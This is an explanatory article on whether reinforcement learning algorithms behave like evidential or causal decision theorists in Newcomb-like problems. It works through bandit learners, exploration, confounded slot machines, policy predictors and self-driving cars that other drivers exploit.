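# Which decision theory learning algorithms follow in Newcomb-like problems

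## What is a Newcomb-like problem, and what do the rival theories advise?

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which the payoff depends on both the agent's action and a prediction of that action. The name comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Philosophers have since used such problems to test theories of rational choice, because the two leading theories, evidential and causal decision theory, often prescribe opposite choices.

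Computer scientists also encounter these problems in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves its behaviour by trying actions and recording the rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard methods assume a fixed environment that does not depend on how the agent is disposed to act. That assumption fails once people or other programs can predict what the algorithm will do. What the standard methods then learn to do, and whether their behaviour fits either theory, depend partly on mathematics and partly on how the predictor works.

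### Two boxes and two arguments

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes: a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

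| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) specifies that the agent has plenty of time to think after the boxes' contents are fixed, a condition most presentations leave unstated. Nothing the agent thinks during that time can affect what is in the opaque box.

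The argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column, so it is better whatever the forecast was. Decision theorists call this dominance. The argument for one-boxing is that, given the predictor's record, an agent who takes one box will very probably find the million there, and an agent who takes both will very probably leave with $1,000. The expected payoff of one-boxing is therefore far greater.

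The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the case for two-boxing with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which option pays more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice even without having such a friend. One-boxers reply that most earlier players who one-boxed are millionaires, while most who two-boxed are not. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying a more expensive ticket would make nobody rich. On their view, the one-boxers would have received the million either way and gave up $1,000 by not taking both boxes.

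### The two theories as formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action a with the highest E[U | a], the expected utility U conditional on the agent's taking a. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead uses E[U | do(a)], the expected utility if an outside intervention set the action to a without changing anything the action does not cause. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) builds on definitions of this kind and draws Newcomb's problem as a causal diagram with no arrow from the action to the prediction, since the prediction comes first. The action and the prediction are still correlated because both depend on earlier facts about the agent.

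Take a predictor that is right 90% of the time, both about one-boxers and about two-boxers. For EDT, as Neal calculates, the two values are:

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For CDT, let m be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Since no action can alter the contents, the same m appears in both lines:

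- one-boxing: m × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, the expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of m, regardless of the predictor's 90% accuracy. Under EDT, accuracy matters, and one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The theories therefore disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick thought that nearly everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 60%. Neal doubts this and thinks many people would still take only one.

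The formulas can give different results when an action is evidence about things it does not cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines "Newcomblike" problems as those where such evidence is present. These problems need not involve a literal predictor, and the usual example without one is medical. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns a utility of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to both and −10 to cancer without smoking. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, E[U | a] is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. EDT therefore seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about one's genes. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whether or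 not the gene is present.

Defenders of EDT answer this case with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can feel whether it has that desire. Once the agent takes that feeling into account, smoking adds no further evidence about the gene, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT also recommends smoking. The defence depends on the agent knowing the relevant facts about itself, and people often lack this knowledge.

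The dispute over Newcomb's problem has lasted for 57 years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the more common view among those who distinguish the theories, but there is no consensus. Part of the disagreement concerns whether to evaluate the choice itself or the disposition behind it. The encyclopedia describes a reconciliation on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, but still irrational to take only one box when the time comes. Sjölander models a similar idea by asking which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which instilling CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. In this model, CDT earns more if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With Nozick's sums that ratio is 0.001,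 so a population of causal decision theorists does better only if the predictor's forecasts barely depend on how its subjects decide.

### A choice that is evidence against itself

CDT at least gives a steady answer in Newcomb's problem, but it does not in *Death in Damascus*, a case from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book drawn up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if the book names the city that person is in.

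Suppose that survival is worth 10 and death 0, and let d be the man's probability that the book says Damascus. Staying has a causal expected utility of 10(1 − d), and leaving has 10d. If the man leans towards Aleppo, his leaning is evidence that the book says Aleppo, so d falls, perhaps to 0.1. Staying is then worth 9 and leaving 1. If he changes his mind and leans towards staying, d rises and leaving has the higher expected utility. Under EDT, the two options are equally good if the book is equally reliable about both cities, because their conditional expected payoffs are then equal.

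The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called a decision "ratifiable" if the chosen act still comes out best once the agent takes into account the evidence that the decision itself provides. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable, but tossing a coin is if Death cannot foresee how it lands.

The coin also gives the man a 50% chance of survival, compared with 10% if he simply picks a city and the book is 90% reliable.

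### What a learning algorithm computes

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the ordinary model, a Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A problem with a single state is called a bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and the agent chooses among the same levers in every round. Newcomb's problem, played repeatedly, is a bandit with two levers, though not an ordinary one if the payouts depend on the agent's policy.

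The action value, written q, is the expected reward of an action in a state while the agent follows a given policy, and in problems with many steps it includes later rewards at a discount. The agent does not know q. A value-based learner keeps an estimate, written Q, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known rule for revising the estimate is Q-learning. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the new estimate is

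Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount on future rewards. In a bandit there is no later state to plan for, so γ can be 0 and the rule shrinks to Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr. If the estimate for an action is 8, the reward is 15 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 8.7. The estimates for the other actions stay as they were. With α set to 1/n on the nth trial of an action, Q is simply the average of the rewards that the action has brought so far.

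A learner has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, one unlucky early trial could make it miss a good action for ever. An ε-greedy learner takes the apparently best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks among the rest. A softmax learner gives every action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 5, it takes the better one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 5 and more than 99% of the time at a temperature of 1. Designers commonly shrink ε or τ over time. According to Kang's lecture slides, ε-greedy exploration ensures that the estimates converge to the true action values in an ordinary bandit, because the learner samples every action many times. This guarantee assumes that the action values don't change as the learner's behaviour changes.

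The Q-learning rule contains no instruction to compute E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)], and the programmer supplies no causal diagram or assumptions about predictors. We therefore have to infer which decision theory the algorithm follows, if any, from its behavior. There are reasonable grounds for guessing either evidential or causal decision theory.

Q(a) looks like a conditional expectation because it is an average over the occasions on which the agent took a. Oesterheld (2018) shows that learning to do what has worked well in the past results in EDT. However, a learner that explores picks some of its actions at random, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns patients to treatments in order to measure causal effects.

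*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives an example of what a randomized trial can miss. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, presumably by enough to outweigh the longer journeys, so the experiment supports careful driving. Now suppose the manufacturer sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off. Journeys take much longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears. The experiment measured the effect of one day's driving style while the car's reputation stayed fixed, but driving carefully every day changed that reputation.

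### Predicting the action or predicting the policy

The car's fellow drivers know its general habits but not its random choice on a particular morning. In Newcomb's problem, they would be a policy predictor, which knows the probability of each action but not which one the agent will draw. An action predictor makes forecasts that correlate with the action the agent actually takes, even if the agent chooses it at random. Most philosophical versions of the problem have an action predictor, or an agent who does not randomise, in which case the difference hardly matters.

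An agent's knowledge of its own action probabilities can change what its action is evidence for. Neal illustrates this with a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and forecasts each person's likelier action is right 80% of the time. But someone who knows they belong to the first group can infer that the forecast was one-boxing, so the predictor is certainly right if they take one box and certainly wrong if they take two. Their final action gives them no evidence about the contents of the opaque box. This is the tickle defence again, with the agent's own probabilities in place of the felt desire.

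In a small numerical version from Bell and colleagues, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing then yields 10p on average and two-boxing yields 5 + 10p. The policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p), which simplifies to 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
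|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, yet the agent earns more the less often it two-boxes. Both of the original arguments are sound here, because the dominance argument compares actions and the argument for one-boxing compares policies. The best policy is always to one-box (p = 1), though an agent following it would gain 5 by two-boxing once if that left its policy unchanged.

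With the same sums but an action predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing pays 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and two-boxing pays 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6. One-boxing has the higher average whenever the accuracy exceeds 75%. These averages do not depend on p. Bell and colleagues note that a problem of this sort fits into a regular Markov decision process and is nothing unusual from the learner's point of view.

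EDT's advice is also ambiguous for the policy predictor. Neal reports that for a predictor proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which likewise fills the opaque box with probability p, EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0. EDT gives this advice if the agent conditions on its choice of policy. If the agent already knows its p and conditions only on its next action, it compares 10p for one box with 5 + 10p for both, and takes both. A theory of rational choice for agents that randomise must specify which comparison to use. A learner that keeps one running average per action in effect makes the second.

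Philosophers have mostly been able to set randomisation aside. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will randomise. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, but thinks that people facing the standard problem typically have no reason to toss a coin. Learning algorithms, however, randomise by design because they explore. Bell and colleagues argue that the policy predictor is also more realistic for AI, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code can work out the distribution it draws from or estimate it by running the code many times. The forecast may also be noisy. Aryal and colleagues use a predictor of accuracy α that reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. This equals p when α is 1 and one half when α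 is 0.5. None of these predictors knows the outcome of the draw. One that also knew the seed of the program's random number generator could compute each draw in advance, and would be an action predictor.

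## When does learning from past rewards lead to one-boxing?

A learner that repeats whatever has paid well will come to one-box if the predictor's forecasts are accurate enough and stay correlated with all the learner's actions, including random ones. Its past payments are then large for one-boxing and small for two-boxing. If the correlation disappears whenever the learner acts at random, two-boxing pays more on average in those random rounds.

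### Repeating what has paid well

Psychologists call the tendency to repeat rewarded behaviour the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, applies it to a series of Newcomb-like problems with a similar structure. In each new problem, the agent takes the action that was followed by high rewards in earlier ones. Oesterheld shows that an agent who learns this way follows EDT, and calls the result trivial to prove.

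For an action predictor, suppose the agent's estimate Q(a) is the average of the rewards it has received so far when taking action a, regardless of what caused them. If these rewards are independent draws from one distribution, then by the law of large numbers Q(a) converges to E[R | a], the mean reward in rounds where the agent takes a. EDT ranks actions by the same quantity, with reward in place of utility.

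When the predictor is right 90% of the time, the average rewards settle near EDT's values of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so an agent that chooses the action with the higher average will one-box.

The accuracy at which the two actions tie depends only on the sizes of the prizes. Let the transparent box hold s and the opaque box L or nothing. At accuracy x, one-boxing earns xL on average and two-boxing earns s + (1 − x)L, so they tie when x = 1/2 + s/(2L). This gives 50.05% for the traditional sums and 75% for the boxes with 5 and 10. Aryal and colleagues use boxes of 1 and 10 and find the tie at 55% for their policy predictor, which matches the formula. However, their agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

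The formula describes learning in the limit and leaves out how many trials the learner needs. At 90% accuracy, the average rewards of the two actions differ by $799,000, and a handful of trials will usually show which is higher. At 51%, the gap is $19,000, while the reward from a single round typically lies about $500,000 from its mean. The learner needs about 5,500 trials of each action before the gap is twice its standard error. With fewer trials, it may well two-box by bad luck, which would not be evidence about its decision theory.

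Oesterheld argues that the law of effect, though simple, is worth taking seriously because it needs only the rewards that the agent did receive. Nobody can observe what an agent would have received had it chosen differently, so the dispute between decision theories can seem impossible to test. Sjölander distinguishes the true conditional expectation in a population from an agent's own model of it, which may be wrong. Averaging past rewards is one way to form such a model.

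A causal decision theorist can accept this result and still recommend two-boxing. The learner's two averages come from different mixtures of rounds, because the opaque box was full in 90% of the one-boxing rounds but only 10% of the two-boxing rounds. If the learner recorded the contents after each round and grouped the rounds by them, two-boxing would be $1,000 ahead in both groups, which is the dominance argument applied to data. The learner can't use the grouped record directly, because it has to choose before it knows the contents, but a designer could have it compare actions within each group. Averaging by action alone is therefore a design choice that affects which action the learner prefers, even though it is the default in almost every bandit algorithm.

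The proof also requires each action's rewards to keep the same distribution throughout. An action predictor of fixed accuracy guarantees this. The condition may not hold if the predictor revises its forecasts based on past play, or if it is a policy predictor, because the rewards then change with the learner's policy.

### Repair robots

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran standard learning algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem about underwater repairs. Two oil wells leak at once. A robot can repair one leak, and a human in a small submarine can repair the other, but they cannot communicate. A robot that repairs its leak while the other stays open suffers severe damage. The robot's payoffs, in which the human's predicted behaviour takes the place of the forecast, are:

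| | Human repairs | Human does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Not repairing is better by 1,000 in both columns, so it corresponds to two-boxing. Adding 4,000 to every entry and dividing by 200 turns the table into 10 and 0 for repairing and 15 and 5 for not repairing. Those are exactly the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, and the tie should again come at 0.75. In the original units, with x the probability that the prediction matches the robot's choice, the expected payoffs are:

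- repairing: −2,000x − 4,000(1 − x) = −4,000 + 2,000x
- not repairing: −3,000x − 1,000(1 − x) = −1,000 − 2,000x

These are equal when 4,000x = 3,000, so x = 0.75. For the human, repairing alone would mean losing 1,000,000, and the same calculation gives a tie at 0.999.

Meyer and colleagues describe their probability as the chance that the partner repairs, but their formulas only work if it is the chance that the partner's behaviour matches the robot's. If the partner repaired with a fixed probability whatever the robot did, not repairing would be better by 1,000 at every value of that probability, and there would be no threshold.

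One of the two learners used SARSA, which is like Q-learning but updates its estimates with the value of the action it takes next instead of the highest value available. Its learning rate was 0.1 and its discount factor 0.9. The other learner kept plain averages. Both chose ε-greedily, and the reported ε for SARSA was 0.1. A third agent calculated the expected payoffs directly, for comparison. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

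SARSA learned never to repair when the accuracy was close to zero and always to repair when it was very high. Around 0.75 it chose at random. The averaging learner behaved the same way but stayed closer to the calculated solution, as one would expect from the two update rules. At an accuracy of 0.8, the expected payoffs differ by only 200, while the payoff from one action varies by 2,000 from round to round. SARSA's constant learning rate keeps its estimates fluctuating, whereas a plain average settles down.

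The same researchers also tried a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, in which the partner cooperated with a fixed probability. Both algorithms learned not to repair when the robot counted only its own losses. They learned to repair when it received the sum of both robots' losses, since the total is −4,000 if both repair, −5,000 if one does and −6,000 if neither does. So the same algorithms that learned the "one-boxing" action against a partner whose behaviour matched theirs often enough learned the "two-boxing" action when the partner's behaviour was independent of theirs and the robot counted only its own losses.

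These results mostly confirm the arithmetic. Meyer and colleagues fixed the predictor's accuracy for each simulation, so each action had a constant average payoff and the learner faced an ordinary two-armed bandit. Any competent bandit algorithm should find the better arm. The prediction was also equally accurate on the steps where the learner explored at random. The experiment could not show what happens when a predictor knows only the learner's probabilities, or when it forecasts from the learner's earlier choices. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reaches the "maximum expected utility solution". In their Newcomb problem, this is EDT's solution because their formulas weight each payoff by its probability given the action.

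### Random exploration as an experiment

Now suppose the predictor foresees the learner's deliberate choices but not its exploratory ones. In exploratory rounds, the learner tosses a coin to decide whether to take one box or two, after the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The coin is independent of the box's contents, so the box is full equally often whether the learner takes one box or two, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average in these rounds.

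These averages estimate CDT's quantity, E[R | do(a)], because the coin sets the action independently of anything that influenced the forecast. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) notes that the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended random assignment for the same reason, since it removes the influence of unmeasured confounders, which are factors that affect both the treatment and the outcome.

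If the predictor can foresee the coin, exploration doesn't change the average rewards, because the forecasts are still right 90% of the time. Random exploration changes which quantity a learner estimates only if the randomness is independent of whatever determines the rewards.

With the traditional payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the learner in this experiment would learn to two-box very slowly. If the opaque box is full half the time, the learner must detect a $1,000 difference in average reward when the rewards have a standard deviation of $500,000. It needs about two million trials of each action before the difference is twice its standard error. With payoffs of 5 and 10, it needs only eight trials of each.

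Most learners also keep a single average for each action, which combines deliberate and exploratory rounds. The smoking case shows how much the proportions of the two matter. In this version, a program deals with a new person in each round. Half of all people carry the gene. Every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does. 80% of carriers want to smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. The utilities are the same as in the earlier version.

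| | Average for smoking | Average for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| People do as they wish | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |
| A coin decides | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

In Sjölander's terms, the first row compares people who smoke with people who don't, and the second compares a world where everyone smokes with a world where nobody does. A program that learns from the first row recommends abstaining, as EDT seems to, and one that learns from the second recommends smoking, as CDT does.

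Suppose a coin decides whether each person in a share e of the population smokes, while the rest do as they wish. The proportion of carriers is then 0.8 − 0.3e among smokers and 0.2 + 0.3e among abstainers. The pooled averages are −7 + 3e for smoking and −2 − 3e for abstaining, so smoking has the higher average only if e is greater than 5/6. At the 10% exploration rate that Meyer and colleagues used, the averages would be −6.7 and −2.3, and the program would still recommend abstaining. The program can learn the causal effect from a little randomisation only if it analyses the randomised cases separately.

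The program could also record what each person wanted before the coin fell. Among those who wanted to smoke, 80% carry the gene whether or not they smoke, so smoking averages −7 and abstaining −8. Among those who did not want to, smoking averages −1 and abstaining −2. Smoking is better by 1 in both groups. This comparison is a statistical version of the tickle defence. The coin is still useful because without it everyone in this example would act on their desire, leaving nobody to compare them with.

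The medical case only partly carries over to software. If a program picks every person's action using only its own estimates and a random number generator, the gene cannot influence the choice, and even the program's deliberate choices are free of confounding. Confounding returns when an unrecorded factor influences both the actions in the data and the rewards. Such a factor could be a person's desire, or the state of the program itself if a predictor has examined it.

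### Acting against one's inclination

Recording an inclination can do more than remove a bias. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking together determine which machine the gambler is inclined to play, though the gamblers don't know this. The two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The machines can sense both conditions, and the casino sets them to pay out less often on the machine the gambler is inclined to play.

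A sober gambler wins 10% of the time on the machine they prefer and would win 50% of the time on the other. For a drunk gambler, the figures are 20% and 40%. Gamblers who play the machine they prefer therefore win 15% of the time on average. To check whether the casino meets a legal minimum of 30%, state inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random. They measure a win rate of 30% on both machines, so the casino passes.

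The two machines look equally good in both sets of figures. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran several standard bandit algorithms on the problem, including ε-greedy, and none did better than random guessing. These algorithms estimate each machine's average payout under intervention, and the two averages are equal. But a gambler who notices which machine they are about to play and plays the other one instead wins 45% of the time.

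In causal inference notation, such a gambler compares E[Y_a | X = x] across the actions a, where x is the machine the gambler is inclined to play, a is the machine actually played, and Y_a is the result that playing a would bring. An ordinary bandit algorithm compares E[Y | do(a)], which averages over all inclinations and so loses the information they carry about the hidden conditions.

In a second casino the two simpler methods disagree:

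| Winning rate | First casino, M1 | First casino, M2 | Second casino, M1 | Second casino, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamblers follow their inclination | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A coin chooses the machine | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Gamblers inclined to the other machine | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the second casino, someone who watches the other gamblers will favour M1, while someone who runs a randomised experiment will favour M2. Always playing M1 wins 35% of the time, less than the 40% the watcher observed, and always playing M2 wins 37.5%. The best plan is again to act against one's inclination, which wins 60% of the time for those who prefer M1 and 30% for those who prefer M2, or 45% overall.

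The simulations used Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that plays each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. Each of the 1,000 runs had 1,000 rounds. Regret was the winnings lost compared with a player who knows the hidden conditions. In the first casino, standard Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150.47, or about 0.15 per round, which is the difference between a 30% winning rate and a 45% one. A version that recorded the inclination as an extra observation had a regret of 11.03. A third version also started from the existing data on gamblers who followed their inclinations, so it mainly had to learn what happens when they don't. Its regret was 0.94. In the second casino, the three versions had regrets of 83.56, 13.39 and 4.71. Most of the improvement came from recording the inclination.

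The casino predicts only which machine the gambler is inclined to choose and sets the payouts accordingly, much as Death in the Damascus story waits in the city where he expects to find the man. The payouts do not depend on whether the gambler then follows that inclination. If the casino could predict the final choice and always paid less on that machine, switching would gain nothing.

The successful gambler is also hard to classify as an evidentialist or a causalist. If the gambler makes the final choice by tossing a coin, then once the inclination is known, the choice gives no further evidence about drunkenness or blinking lights. The conditional and interventional averages within each group are then equal, so EDT and CDT both recommend switching. The standard algorithms failed because they ignored an observation that both theories would recommend using.

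Later researchers have built the idea into a general method, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee call counterfactual randomisation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The method interrupts an agent just before it acts, records the action it intends, and only then chooses an action at random. If the agent changes its mind while deliberating, only its last intention counts. Their version of UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain, runs a separate copy for each intended action. Its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whereas an algorithm that ignores intentions keeps losing a constant amount per round in the casino.

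They also prove that the best policy that uses the intention is never worse than the best one that ignores it, because a policy given the intention can always disregard it. The two do equally well if no hidden factor affects both the intended action and the reward. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) gives further conditions for equal performance, stated in terms of causal diagrams, and extends the approach to sequences of actions.

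In one multi-step example, a shop manager decides when to restock. Unrecorded factors affect both the manager's decisions and the profits, and in the numerical version the manager's intuitions are reliably bad. The expected reward per step is 0.1 if a computer system carries out the manager's intended decision and 0.9 if it does the opposite. The best system therefore needs to know the intended decision so that it can do the opposite. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, because a fully automatic system would lose the information in the manager's intention.

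The method requires an intention that someone can intercept, so it does not work for a learner whose action comes directly from its estimates, with no earlier inclination to record. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses the more general question of which counterfactual quantities an experiment can measure. It draws on work by Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in which an experimenter changes the value that some mechanisms receive from a variable while others still receive the original value. Some counterfactuals are clearly defined, but no available physical procedure can sample them.

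### Learning from someone else's records

Q-learning can use experience that another agent has collected, because its update rule needs only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Designers often train on logs of such experience when live exploration would be expensive or dangerous. Unless the actions were randomised, however, the logs give the expected reward given each action, E[R | a], among the people or programs that produced them.

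Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl illustrate the danger with doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. These patients are better nourished and would have recovered anyway. Poorer patients tend to have weaker immune systems and react badly to the drug, but they seldom receive it, so the drug looks more effective in the records than it is. A learner that averages recoveries by treatment will overestimate the drug's effectiveness, and more records of the same kind will make it more confident in that estimate.

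If the doctors had chosen treatments using only recorded facts and chance, the conditional and interventional averages would be equal among patients with the same recorded facts. The learner could then recover the causal effect by comparing those patients, provided that both treatments occurred in each group. When the records omit something relevant in a problem with several steps, the logs can be misleading about both the reward for an action and the probability of each next state, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee show. Q-learning then carries the errors back to earlier states, because each estimate includes the estimated value of the next state.

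It is hard to predict how bad the result will be from the amount of missing information. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) tests a bandit algorithm that uses logged data alongside its own trials, and hides a varying number of confounders from it. Regret was lowest when none were hidden, but otherwise showed no clear relationship with the number hidden, since each missing confounder can raise or lower the estimates.

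A log of people playing Newcomb's problem would have the same weakness. If the predictor was right about 90% of them, a learner trained on the log would one-box, expecting $900,000. But the predictor might have worked by reading faces, which would not help it forecast a program. If it fills the box half the time when the program plays, one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The learner then loses $1,000 per round, and it will not correct the mistake if it stops learning after training. The opposite mistake costs far more. A learner trained only on choices made by coin tosses that the predictor could not foresee would eventually learn to two-box. If it then met a predictor that forecast its actions with 90% accuracy, it would average $101,000 instead of $900,000.

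## What does a learner do when the predictor knows its policy?

Against a policy predictor, a value-based learner that keeps exploring will settle on two-boxing if it settles at all, however accurate the predictor is. This follows from a theorem that Bell and colleagues proved for a wide class of Newcomb-like problems. The theorem shows that such a learner can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available, given that the learner follows that policy. In some problems this policy also earns the most, but in Newcomb's problem it earns the least.

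### Newcomb-like decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a), a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. A Newcomb-like decision process (NDP) has the same five components, but T and R also take the policy π as an input, written T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The rewards are bounded, and 0 ≤ γ < 1.

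The two functions must cover every action, including those the policy never takes. In Newcomb's problem, the model therefore specifies what a committed one-boxer would get by taking both boxes, which is 15 when the boxes hold 5 and 10.

An NDP can therefore represent a policy predictor, which Bell and colleagues consider more realistic for AI than an action predictor. Most of their results assume that the NDP is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. They assume this partly for mathematical convenience, but they also think it is realistic. If the predictor estimates the probabilities by running the program repeatedly, its results vary smoothly with the policy. For example, if a program one-boxes with probability 0.999, there is about a 99% chance that it one-boxes in all of ten trial runs.

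### Cautious cars

Bell and colleagues motivate the model with a self-driving car that drives carefully every day and so teaches other drivers to cut it off. MIT Technology Review's *Humans Will Bully Mild-Mannered Autonomous Cars* had already pointed out in 2016 that people could take advantage of cars that always brake for them. According to Discover Magazine's *Volvo fears human drivers will bully driverless cars*, Volvo planned to leave its test cars unmarked so that other drivers could not single them out. Other drivers would then treat such a car as they treat human drivers in general, and its own policy would have less effect on how they treat it.

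*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2019) tested the idea with an online game. Each participant drove towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other end. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. For one group, the self-driving car always backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it, even when the car had the right of way. All 16 people in this group who exploited the car once did so again. For a second group, the car retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge until the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. In that group, 14 of the 31 people who exploited the car stopped after the first time. The retaliating car also sounded its horn, which may explain some of the difference, although the participants' comments mostly point to the punishment.

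Evidence from real roads is more recent and harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Among vehicles travelling at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. However, gaps of less than 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo car, the two vehicles were not closing on each other, so the shorter gaps were probably less dangerous than their length suggests.

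These figures fit the example, but they do not show that drivers were responding to the car's policy. Waymo cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge may itself affect how people cut in. That would be a response to what the car is doing at the time, which an ordinary Markov decision process can represent. In an NDP, drivers also respond to what they expect the car to do. The best evidence that real drivers do this is a field experiment described in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025), in which people driving behind an automated car behaved differently only when they could see that it was automated. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* adds an anecdote from a driver who goes first at stop signs because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop".

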